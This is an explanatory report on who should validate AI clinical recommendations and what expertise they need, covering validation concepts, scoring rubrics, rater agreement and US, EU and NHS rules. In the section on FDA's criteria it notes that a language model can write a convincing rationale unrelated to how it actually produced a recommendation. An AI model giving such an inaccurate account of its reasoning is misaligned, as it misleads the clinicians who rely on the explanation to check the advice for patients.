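# Validators of AI Clinical Recommendations and the Expertise They Need

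## What it means to validate a clinical recommendation

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. Simple systems warn that two drugs interact or remind the clinician that a screening test is due. Newer systems, many of which run on large language models (programs that generate text), propose a diagnosis or draft a treatment plan. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that its recommendations are acceptable for their intended use. Much of that evidence comes from people, and a validator is a person whose judgement is used as evidence.

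Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* that the usual statistical measures of a model's accuracy cannot show whether its advice is clinically useful. They reviewed 142 studies that used human evaluators, and clinical decision support was the most common application, at 28.1% of the tasks.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The clinician can still choose another drug.

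### Technical testing and clinical validation

Suppose the program reads only those three inputs. A woman arrives with pneumonia and a severe penicillin allergy. The program extracts her symptoms correctly, finds her last hospital stay, and applies its rules as its designers wrote them, but it recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin that could kill her.

*Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, separates analytical validation from clinical validation. Analytical validation means checking that the software processes its input correctly and generates accurate, reliable and precise output. Clinical validation means checking that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of clinical care. In plain terms, the advice must be right, safe and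 usable for these patients. The document adds a prior question, which is whether the output has an accepted link to the condition. For the antibiotic program, that means checking whether earlier antibiotic use bears on which drug will work now.

Analytical and clinical validation overlap. IMDRF also includes checking whether the specification meets users' needs in analytical validation, and a careful engineer might catch the missing allergy field there. But someone needs clinical knowledge to recognize that the field matters.

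The vocabulary is not settled either. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), from a joint group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, reserves "clinical validation" for clinical or interventional studies. By that definition, having physicians score a hundred stored answers is not clinical validation. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for a stage of tuning a model, but IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft, advises against that use for medical devices. FDA withdrew its guidance "Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation" on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's note *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), though the IMDRF draft still quotes the 2017 definitions. The broad sense of "validation" fits the work of validators best, provided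 nobody takes a panel's scores as proof that patients do better.

### Three points of human judgement

Before release, validators work through a test set, a fixed collection of cases with the system's output for each. They compare each output with a reference standard, the answer or judgement treated as correct for scoring. The standard might be a guideline, a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, or the decision of a group of specialists. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, a study of a rare cancer of the gut, used the decisions of a multidisciplinary tumour team. Five surgeons and oncologists rated each recommendation from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the team's decision.

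In that study, when a recommendation received a low score (3 or less), two senior surgeons rated whether the model had understood the case and whether its advice followed the German guideline. This second review seems worth copying, because a recommendation can differ from the team's choice and still be medically defensible.

A single "no" is one result in a test set, and the release decision depends on how the whole set measures up against acceptance criteria. Under the IMDRF draft, manufacturers should set out these criteria during planning. How much failure is tolerable depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later step in the workflow would catch an error, and whether treatment can follow without a clinician stepping in. If the results fall short, the manufacturer can fix the system, narrow its intended use (to adults only, for example) or keep it off the market.

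At the point of care, a clinician judges one recommendation for one patient, such as an antibiotic, before anyone knows whether it will work. She has the record, her examination, what the patient tells her, the guideline, and whatever the software displays about its reasons. FDA recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs, so that she can rely on her own judgement and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. If she rejects the recommendation, she prescribes something else, which protects this patient but helps later patients only if the system logs the override and somebody reads the log.

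After release, clinicians can audit a sample of real outputs. Unlike a test set, these cases show what the user did with the recommendation and, often, how the patient fared. Clinicians can compare the advice with current guidelines and with the system's performance at release. The IMDRF draft suggests keeping logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and user interactions, which would let an auditor reconstruct the case. Automated monitoring can detect a shift in the mix of patients or a jump in overrides, but a clinician has to read the case to judge whether the advice was wrong. An audit of overridden recommendations alone would miss bad advice that the user accepted, which is the most dangerous kind.

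A "no" at audit leads to an investigation. ITU calls for algorithmic audits to find out how an error or adverse event happened. Depending on the cause, the maker might change the labelling, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, and the hospital might need to recall patients. A generative model can answer the same case differently on different days, so a single odd output is weak evidence that the system has deteriorated. A pattern across the sample is stronger evidence, though one dangerous output still needs a response.

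### Who does what

People confuse the roles in validation partly because physicians may fill all of them. Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical project that keeps most of these roles separate. A hospital system wants to test a language model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Triage experts decide each of 130 cases without seeing the model's output, and their decisions become the reference standard. Three emergency physicians and three nurses, none of them among those experts, then act as validators by comparing the model's outputs with the reference standard and with their own assessments.

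When validators disagree, an adjudicator or panel resolves their judgements into a single decision. In *Can large language models be trusted?*, a study of answers about perinatal depression, a third senior physician resolved disagreements between two raters. The adjudicator settles disputed scores but has no authority to release the product.

That authority belongs to whoever signs off on clinical safety. A clinical safety lead considers the panel's results, the known hazards and the safeguards against them, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the triage example, the results go to the chief medical informatics officer and the department's leadership. Good average scores may not be enough for approval, since a triage tool that gets 95% of cases right should still fail if the other 5% are all missed heart attacks. Finally, the user is the point-of-care reviewer, the clinician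 who checks one recommendation for one patient before acting on it.

Combining these roles weakens the evidence. An expert who writes the reference answer and then scores outputs against it is partly measuring agreement with their own judgment. The bone-cancer study *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models* used two raters who had not written the questions or tested the models. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, the model's developer ran the evaluation, but the physicians were outside contractors who had not helped develop the model. They had worked with the company before, so this reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. The roles of user and validator also need to be kept separate. Even if a validator has approved a hundred antibiotic recommendations, the user still needs to check the next one. A tired user's click on "accept"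 is also poor evidence that the advice was good.

### What a validator scores

Tam and colleagues sorted the qualities that researchers ask people to rate into 17 dimensions. Six of them cover most of what matters in a treatment recommendation. The definitions here follow theirs, but use "completeness" for their "comprehensiveness" and "safety" for their "harm". The example failures are invented.

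| Quality | What the validator asks | A failure by the antibiotic program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is the content factually correct and free of errors? | It recommends a drug that does not act on the likely bacteria |
| Completeness | Does it cover every critical aspect? | It gives the drug but no dose or duration |
| Relevance | Does it address the question without unrelated material? | It discusses vaccination when the clinician needs a treatment |
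| Safety | Could someone come to harm by following it? | It recommends amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy |
| Clarity | Can the clinician easily understand it? | It lists two drugs and leaves unclear whether to give one or both |
| Consistency | Do similar queries get answers of the same quality? | It recommends a different drug when the same case runs again |

Consistency is the only criterion that a validator cannot judge from a single output. The evaluation has to include several runs of the same case, or of reworded versions of it, and the validator has to see all the outputs.

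A rubric is a written list of criteria, with scoring rules, that validators apply to an output. Without one, a physician who dislikes long answers and a physician who worries about omissions can give the same text very different marks, and readers can't tell why from the scores. The scoring rules matter more than the list of criteria. The bone-cancer raters used a four-point scale with a description for each point: 4 for a comprehensive answer, 3 for correct but incomplete, 2 for a mixture of correct and incorrect or outdated material, and 1 for completely incorrect. That scale is easy to apply, but it combines accuracy and completeness in one number. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, which tested five models on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, three specialists gave separate four-point ratings for accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. They then answered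 yes or no on whether the text contained fabricated information and whether it needed editing before clinical use. Yes-or-no items suit faults that an answer's other strengths should not offset.

Harm is harder to rate. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, scored 11 domains from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with separate entries for the likelihood of harm and its severity. Separating them makes sense because a rare fatal error and a common trivial one call for different responses. But a 5 for "severity of potential harm" presumably means little harm, and a hurried rater could easily take it to mean severe harm. The study's six family physicians reviewed the rubric and its clinical intent before scoring, and discussed unclear ratings. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models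 in Secondary Hypertension*, three specialists first compared their readings of the rubric on two pilot cases.

How to weight the scores is also a clinical decision. CLEVER gave factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness equal weight, which the paper lists among its limitations. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for factuality and 5 for each of the others averages 3.7, so wrong advice can still receive a respectable score.

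Blinding means hiding from validators which system or person produced an answer. It guards against raters marking down a model they distrust or favouring a colleague. In the myeloma study, the researchers removed model names, metadata and formatting features and put every answer in the same font and layout. The bone-cancer study used random codes, which also hid whether an answer came from a first or a repeated run. The myeloma raters knew that every answer came from an AI system, so blinding made the comparison between models fairer but did not address any general attitude towards AI. Blinding is also poorly reported. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 80 gave no explicit information about blinding, 41 (29%) stated that they used it and 20 (14%) did not use it.

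### Measuring agreement between validators

If two qualified people apply the same rubric to the same outputs and get different answers, the scores depend on who did the rating. The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which both raters gave the same answer. For example, if two physicians each label 100 recommendations as safe or unsafe, the percent agreement is the number they labeled the same way.

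| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: safe** | 85 | 5 |
| **Physician A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 recommendations, or 90%. High agreement is expected here because each of them called 90 of the 100 safe. Two people labelling at random at those rates would both say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

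Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement was 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. Tam and colleagues propose that teams revise their guidelines, retrain the raters and repeat the scoring until they reach consensus, for instance a kappa of 0.7 or above, so this pair would have to repeat the process. In the table, at least one physician called 15 of the recommendations unsafe, but both did so for only 5.

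Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the same two physicians had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe recommendations and disagreed on the other ten, with each calling five of them safe, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. When every rating falls in one category, kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, where two evaluators agreed on all 120 responses when they judged whether the model had recognised the problem. Most outputs of a decent system are safe, so validators' ratings will often fall mostly in one category, and a report of their agreement should give the full table of counts alongside the percentage and kappa.

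Ordered scales need weighted kappa, a variant that treats a split between 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than a split between 1 and 5. Any version of kappa should be calculated from the scores raters gave independently, before any discussion, since raters who have persuaded each other will agree. Raters can also agree perfectly and be wrong, as when two physicians both overlook a penicillin allergy.

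## Find out what the law and standards require of validators

The rules that apply to validators come from several branches of law, and each covers a different role. FDA's guidance concerns the clinician who uses the software. California and the federal Medicare program regulate the reviewer who decides whether an insurer will pay for a treatment. European guidance describes the people who assess a device's clinical evidence, and NHS standards in England describe the clinician who manages the safety of a health IT system. The rules can be compared on five possible requirements: a licence, a certain number of years of experience, expertise in the clinical domain, training on the system, and independence from the company whose product or decision is under review.

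FDA's guidance describes software that reads a patient's diagnosis of end-stage renal disease (kidney failure), laboratory results and demographics, then lists treatment options from practice guidelines. Suppose a hospital asks a family physician to confirm the software's advice. She has a full licence and fifteen years in practice but has never managed a patient on dialysis.

### FDA's test of independent review

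In 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to take some CDS software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, who makes the decision.
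4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

Software that meets all four criteria can reach hospitals without FDA clearance, which leaves the clinician to do some of the checking a regulator would otherwise do. The fourth criterion, that the clinician can review the basis of the advice, therefore matters most for validation. FDA explains how to meet it in its current guidance, which it reissued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can meet the criterion another way.

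FDA recommends that the maker name the intended user and patient population, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data, so that the clinician can judge whether they represent her patients. It should also give clinical study results, including any patient groups in which the software's performance varied or was not tested. For the kidney software, the screen might show which edition of the guideline applies and which of the patient's results match its criteria. FDA also warns against information overload and notes that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their explanations work.

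FDA asks much less of the clinician. In the kidney example, it expects her to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice, but she doesn't have to be a nephrologist (a kidney specialist). The four criteria and the recommendations for meeting them don't require a particular specialty, a minimum number of years in practice or a course on the product.

Specialty matters indirectly, because the maker chooses the intended user. Software labeled for nephrologists can mention a measure of dialysis dose without explaining it, but if the label covers all physicians, the explanation has to make sense to family physicians too. A maker that wants a large market has a reason to choose the broader label. Even a clear explanation may not be enough for a family physician, because it is harder to recognize a patient who should be an exception to a guideline than to follow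 the guideline.

#### Automation bias and urgent decisions

FDA says automation bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her. It considers the bias worse in an emergency, when she has less time to consider other information, so it treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth criterion.

FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software can likewise recommend a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it remains a regulated device if it recommends one for acute back pain after an injury.

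The policy makes no exception for expertise. A senior emergency physician with two minutes to decide is in the same position as a junior one, because FDA is concerned that neither has time to check the advice. That seems right, and it means a hospital can't make up for a rushed review by choosing a better-qualified reviewer.

The boundary is still vague, though, because FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, as the law firm Covington points out. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note on the 6 January version from another law firm, Cooley, observes that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The concern could still be right despite the weak citation, and studies of whether clinicians catch software errors are a better test of it.

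#### Software that gives a single answer

The 2026 guidance also depends on a clinical judgement, but FDA does not say who should make it. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Covington and the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) both note that FDA does not explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate.

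Somebody has to establish that only one option is appropriate, and that person needs to know the alternatives. For example, a patient with kidney failure may be able to choose between dialysis at a centre, dialysis at home, a transplant and care without dialysis. A family physician who doesn't know that another option would suit this patient could easily agree that the software's single answer is the only appropriate one. FDA sets no qualifications for whoever makes this judgement.

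Software that reads scans or advises patients directly is still a device. The guidance does not cover the requirements for those products, so it does not help in choosing their validators. Covington adds that FDA does not directly address how AI products, including newer ones such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the four criteria. This omission is serious for the fourth criterion. A language model can write a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it produced the recommendation, so a clinician who reviews the rationale may not have reviewed the actual basis of the advice.

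### Insurance laws that require relevant expertise

US insurance rules cover the reviewer's competence in more detail. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer may check whether it is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. If software recommends refusing payment, a person may have to confirm the refusal. The reviewer is deciding about payment but, much like a validator, has to judge whether the treatment is right for the patient.

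#### California

SB 1120, a 2024 California law, regulates AI, algorithms and other software in utilization review. According to DLA Piper (2024), only a licensed physician or other health care professional may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and that person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. The law also covers medical groups and other contractors that review requests for a health plan. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define "other software tool", so a simple rules program may count as well as a language model. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), which gives guidance on the law's insurance provisions, calls all of these "decision support tools".

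SB 1120 applied an existing competence standard for human reviewers to decisions that involve software. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) describes the law already in force, under which a licensed professional "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues" could approve, modify, delay or deny requests. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's purpose is to ensure that physicians oversee these decisions. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, sponsored the bill.

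It is less clear how much competence the phrase demands. Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020) includes a separate provision on contested insurance claims, in force since 1995, that uses nearly the same words. It defines them as education, training and relevant expertise pertinent to the clinical issues in the claim, and lets the health plan decide whether to use an appropriate specialist. The definition covers only that provision, so it doesn't settle the meaning of SB 1120, but it shows that California lawmakers have used such wording without meaning a matching specialty. On that reading, an insurer could let the family physician review a request for dialysis if it could show that she had relevant education, training and expertise as well as a licence.

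#### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, in which private companies run the plans. *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), changed the rules on who may refuse care under these plans, for coverage from 1 January 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023), a professional who reviews a denial or a request for prior authorization (the plan's approval before treatment) must have expertise in the field of medicine related to the service.

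The requirement is in section 422.566(d) of Title 42 of the federal regulations. In FindLaw's copy, the reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria and hold a current, unrestricted licence to practise in a US state or territory. That copy is marked current to January 2025, but it requires "sufficient medical and other expertise", which does not match the 2023 rule and looks like earlier wording. Intellicure's *Medicare Posts Final Rule for 2024 Policy Changes to Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the rule as requiring expertise "in the field of medicine or health care" appropriate to the disputed service. The official code is the better source for the wording of a compliance policy.

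CMS deliberately kept the word "field," which is broader than "specialty." Physician groups wanted plans to use reviewers of the same specialty as the treating physician, but CMS refused, The Hospitalist reported. It expected plans to use a reviewer of the same specialty in some cases and, in others, one with specialized training, certification or clinical experience in the field. The family physician in the example would probably fail this test because she has no experience of dialysis, though a family physician who had worked in a dialysis clinic for ten years might pass.

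Wound care offers a good argument for this flexibility. Intellicure points out that the field has no recognized specialty, which already makes the expertise rule awkward to apply. A strict same-specialty rule would be even harder to apply, because patients with chronic wounds may see surgeons, dermatologists or podiatrists. However, the plan has a financial interest in the outcome, and it both chooses the reviewer and decides whether the reviewer has enough experience.

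#### A stricter rule in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia does require a matching specialty. Under the D.C. Code, the reviewing physician must have a licence from the District, Maryland or Virginia and be of the "same or similar specialty" as a physician who typically manages the condition or provides the service. For kidney failure, that would normally mean a nephrologist, and the family physician would not qualify regardless of how many courses she had taken.

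The code also requires a physician who refuses care for a child to have a paediatric specialty, so a nephrologist who treats only adults could not refuse dialysis for a six-year-old. Specialty names often hide this kind of mismatch, so a validator's domain should include the patient group as well as the disease.

The District also forbids paying the reviewer according to the number of refusals, which removes one obvious motive to refuse. The reviewer is still only partly independent, because they work under the company's medical director and the company may set medically appropriate performance standards.

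These insurance standards mostly guard against wrongful refusals. The Medicare Advantage rule applies when a plan expects to refuse a request in whole or in part, and the California Assembly analysis refers to denials, delays and modifications. With treatment recommendations, the greater danger is usually that a reviewer will approve an unsafe one. Yet a hospital that adopted the Medicare wording unchanged would need an expert to reject the kidney software's advice but not to accept it.

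### European rules and the NHS

#### The AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that these people can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

The Act's mention of authority is useful. A dialysis nurse may see at once that a recommendation is dangerous, but that won't help the patient if hospital policy lets only a physician stop the order. The Act is much vaguer about competence. It names no profession, specialty or length of experience for clinical systems, so each hospital would have to decide whether the family physician is competent to oversee the kidney software.

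Hospitals also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than before. The date for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, is now 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes the move to deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The Act therefore does not yet oblige hospitals to train the people who oversee high-risk medical devices, but the delay is a poor reason to leave them untrained.

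#### Clinical evaluators of medical devices

The most specific list of qualifications comes from the European Commission's *Clinical Evaluation* (2016), better known as MEDDEV 2.7/1 revision 4, which tells manufacturers how to gather and assess the clinical data on a medical device. Clinical evaluators do this work. The guide is not legally binding, and the Commission wrote it for directives that the EU's Medical Device Regulation later replaced. Pritchard, in *Clinical evaluation reports*, calls it a stepping stone to that regulation.

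The guide sets a minimum of a degree in the relevant field plus five years of documented professional experience. If the task does not require a degree, the minimum is ten years of documented experience. Evaluators should also know about:

- research methods, including the design of clinical investigations and biostatistics;
- information management, such as searching medical databases;
- regulatory requirements;
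- medical writing;
- the device's technology and how people use it;
- the diagnosis and management of the condition, including alternative treatments.

Few people have all of this knowledge, but the guide allows a team. A nephrologist, a statistician, an engineer and a regulatory specialist could cover the list for the kidney software. The manufacturer must be able to justify its choice of evaluators by their qualifications and experience.

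The guide gives "specialist clinical expertise in the relevant medical specialty" as an example of suitable clinical knowledge, but it does not require a specialist. A manufacturer can also accept less or different expertise if it documents and justifies the exception. The family physician has the degree and the years of experience, but she does not meet the separate expectation that evaluators know how to manage the condition, so someone else on the team would have to supply that knowledge.

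The minimum number of years is a rough measure. The guide does not require the experience to be recent, and its section on evaluators does not require a licence. Someone who last treated patients in 2010 could have thirty years of documented experience but an outdated idea of good care.

The guide requires each evaluator to declare their interests. This discloses conflicts of interest to readers but doesn't prevent them, and the section on evaluators doesn't exclude the manufacturer's own employees. Under the guide, the manufacturer should also give evaluators all the data it holds on the device, including complaints, incident reports and unfavourable studies. This may do more to protect their judgement, because even an independent nephrologist can't judge the kidney software fairly if its maker shows her only the cases that went well.

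The guide applies to validators only by analogy. A clinical evaluator reads studies and judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the device, while a panel validator scores individual recommendations. The panel validator may need less biostatistics and more current clinical practice.

European certifiers have a better method of recording expertise. Before many devices can go on sale in the EU, an organization called a notified body must assess them. Under guidance from NBOG, a group that wrote best-practice guides for these bodies, they should keep records of each assessor's education, work experience and training. The records should show knowledge and experience of each type of device the assessor is authorized to cover. The categories are device types and technologies, so authorization for a type of software would not show that somebody understands kidney disease. But a hospital could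 easily keep the same kind of record by clinical domain. The family physician's entry might cover high blood pressure and diabetes in adults, with evidence for each, and leave out dialysis.

#### The clinical safety officer in England

Two NHS standards in England put a named clinician in charge of safety. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organizations that deploy them. In the 2018 versions, both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician, have current registration with a professional body, and understand how to apply risk management in clinical settings.

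The clinical safety officer has much the same job as the clinical safety lead described earlier. The standards do not require the officer to specialize in the system's clinical content, and for a broad system they hardly could, since no clinician specializes in kidney failure, childbirth and depression all at once. The officer can manage how the organization finds and controls hazards, but needs specialist validators to judge whether the advice on dialysis is correct. The officer's signature should not be taken as evidence that a specialist has checked every domain.

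### Comparing the requirements

"None" in the table means the rule sets no such requirement for the person in the first column. Employers and professional bodies may have their own requirements.

| Rule and person covered | Licence | Years of experience | Clinical domain | Training on the system | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance: clinician using the software | Must be a health care professional | None | No specialty named | None; the maker supplies information | Must be able to review the basis of the advice without relying primarily on the software |
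| California SB 1120: insurance reviewer | Yes | None | Competence in the specific clinical issues | None | None |
| Medicare Advantage: reviewer of a refusal | Yes, current and unrestricted | None | Expertise in the relevant field, but not necessarily the same specialty | None | None |
| District of Columbia: insurance reviewer | Yes, from D.C., Maryland or Virginia | None | Same or similar specialty, and a paediatric one to refuse care for a child | None | No pay based on the number of refusals |
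| EU AI Act: person overseeing a high-risk system | None | None | "Necessary" competence, with no specialty named | Yes | None, but must have authority |
| MEDDEV 2.7/1: clinical evaluator | None | Five with a degree, or ten if the task needs no degree | Knowledge of the condition, with a specialist as an example | Knowledge of the technology and its use | Declaration of interests |
| NHS standards: clinical safety officer | Yes, professional registration | No fixed number | No matching specialty | Risk management | None |

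The most important gap is that California, Medicare Advantage and the NHS standards require a licence or registration but not a specialty that matches the advice. A US medical licence generally doesn't limit a physician to one specialty, so a register check would clear a family physician to review advice on dialysis, chemotherapy or brain surgery. California and Medicare Advantage try to close this gap with standards of competence and expertise, but insurers apply those standards to their own reviewers. Only the District of Columbia requires a matching specialty outright.

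The gap is even larger before release, because none of the four US rules in the table sets qualifications for the people who score a system's test cases. If the kidney software meets FDA's four criteria, its maker could have newly qualified doctors score every answer without breaking any of these rules. FDA recommends that the maker describe its validation studies to the user but does not specifically recommend reporting the validators' specialties, so a hospital considering the software should ask for them.

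Training on the system gets little attention outside Europe. A validator with medical expertise may still not know which inputs the software uses. A nephrologist who wrongly assumes that it accounts for a patient's other medicines may approve treatments she would otherwise have questioned. Half an hour with the product's documentation and a few failed cases could prevent that mistake, and it costs far less than recruiting another specialist.

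The requirements are weakest on independence. The District of Columbia limits one form of payment, MEDDEV calls for evaluators to declare their interests, and FDA addresses the clinician's independence from the software but not from the company that sells it. A manufacturer could meet any of these requirements with clinicians on its own payroll. An organization that wants outside judgement will have to require it in its validation plan or its contract with the supplier.

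## List the clinical domains the system covers

Nobody can check whether a validator has the right expertise until the hospital lists the clinical domains the software covers. For example, a record that the family physician can judge advice on blood pressure but not on dialysis is of little use without that list.

The list also keeps a good average score from hiding a weak domain. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) tested language models on drafting templates for specialist consultations. The drafts included 97.4% of the reference items in nephrology but only 61.5% in psychiatry. Newer models still vary by domain. *InclusionMed* (2026) broke down the scores of ten leading models on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of clinical tasks. The median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 49.4 in psychiatry. The gap between models was much wider. In psychiatry, GPT-6 Astra scored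 70.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 30.0. A hospital therefore can't assume its software is weak in the same domains as other software.

### Where the rows come from

Each row of the list describes one kind of advice by specialty, task, patient group, setting, country and language. The natural starting point is the intended-use statement, in which the maker describes what the software does, who uses it and for which patients. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) covers whether the target population is well defined and the user base clearly defined. For example, "Supports hospital clinicians in the care of adults" doesn't make clear whether pregnant women are included. The list should state whether each doubtful group is included.

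The hospital should name specialties using the categories of the register where it will later look up its validators. *MEDSYN* (2026), a test of complex cases, used 17 specialties from the UK General Medical Council's list, which includes renal medicine. American boards treat nephrology as a subspecialty of internal medicine, so a list of the main American specialties would have no row for it.

Tasks need separate rows because diagnosis, drug choice, dosing and triage call for different skills. All ten models in *InclusionMed* scored lower on treatment planning than on assessment and diagnosis. Medical calculation, which dosing often requires, had the lowest median score of the skills compared. A ready-made list can help a hospital notice a task it forgot. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes one from Stanford's MedHELM project, which has 121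 clinician-validated tasks in 22 subcategories.

Country and language matter because guidelines and available drugs differ. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, notes that OpenAI's HealthBench does not cover China-specific guidelines. InclusionMed could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its collection, and 318 of those were American. Translation does not fully solve this. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, dropped a case built around translation because its physicians could not meaningfully adapt it.

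#### Logs of real questions

An intended-use statement describes what the maker expected, but users often ask for something else. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a website where clinicians put their own questions to two models and chose the better answer. About 20% of the conversations went beyond one exchange. About a third of the questions asked for medical knowledge or evidence, another third were about treatment and guidelines, and a fifth were about cases and diagnosis. A hospital that built its list of domains from exam questions would give far too much weight to factual recall.

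Wu and colleagues had a language model sort the questions by use and by specialty, which any hospital with logs could do. But their six specialty groups are too coarse for choosing validators. Obstetrics, for example, would fall under "other subspecialties". Each question also received only one specialty label, so a question about antibiotics for a pregnant woman could easily be labelled only as infectious disease. A clinician should check a sample of the labels, and the hospital should record pregnancy, childhood and kidney failure as extra labels wherever they occur.

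New software has no logs, so the hospital can run it on real cases for a few weeks without showing its recommendations to anyone who treats the patients.

#### Harm from each kind of error

Each row also needs an estimate of harm, because volume is a poor guide to danger. The Coalition for Health AI uses a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) that combines the seriousness of the condition with the role of the advice. Its classes range from I, for advice that only informs the management of a non-serious condition, to IV, for advice used directly to treat or diagnose a critical one. The Coalition wants a licensed clinician to make this assessment.

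The grid doesn't distinguish between types of error. Software that misses a stroke and software that flags a possible stroke in everyone with a headache would get the same class, although the first can leave a patient disabled and the second mostly causes unnecessary scans. It helps to write the worst plausible error next to each row.

A reasonable rule is to split a row of the list when someone qualified to judge one half would not be qualified to judge the other. "Women's health" should be split under this rule. *WHBench* (2026) drew its expert panel for that subject from obstetrics, fertility nursing, gynaecological surgery and cancer care, and orthopaedic surgery. An orthopaedic surgeon might be a good judge of advice on osteoporosis but a poor judge of advice on miscarriage. But every split leaves fewer cases in each row, so a list can soon have too many rows.

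### An example with five domains

Suppose an American hospital has an assistant that gives 1,000 recommendations a month, all in English. To keep the example short, each specialty has one row with its main task.

| Specialty | Task | Patients | Setting | Per month | Worst plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | Diagnosis | Adults | Wards | 400 | Misses sepsis |
| Cardiology | Drug choice | Adults | Wards and clinics | 250 | Recommends a blood thinner after a recent brain bleed |
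| Infectious disease | Drug choice | Adults | Wards | 200 | Recommends an antibiotic that does not treat a bloodstream infection |
| Nephrology | Dosing | Adults with kidney failure | Dialysis unit | 100 | Gives a full dose of a drug that the kidneys can't clear |
| Obstetrics | Triage | Pregnant women | Emergency department | 50 | Sends home a woman with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure |

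The monthly figures are more useful for guiding recruitment than for deciding how many cases to review. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) contacted physicians in proportion to each specialty's share of the questions.

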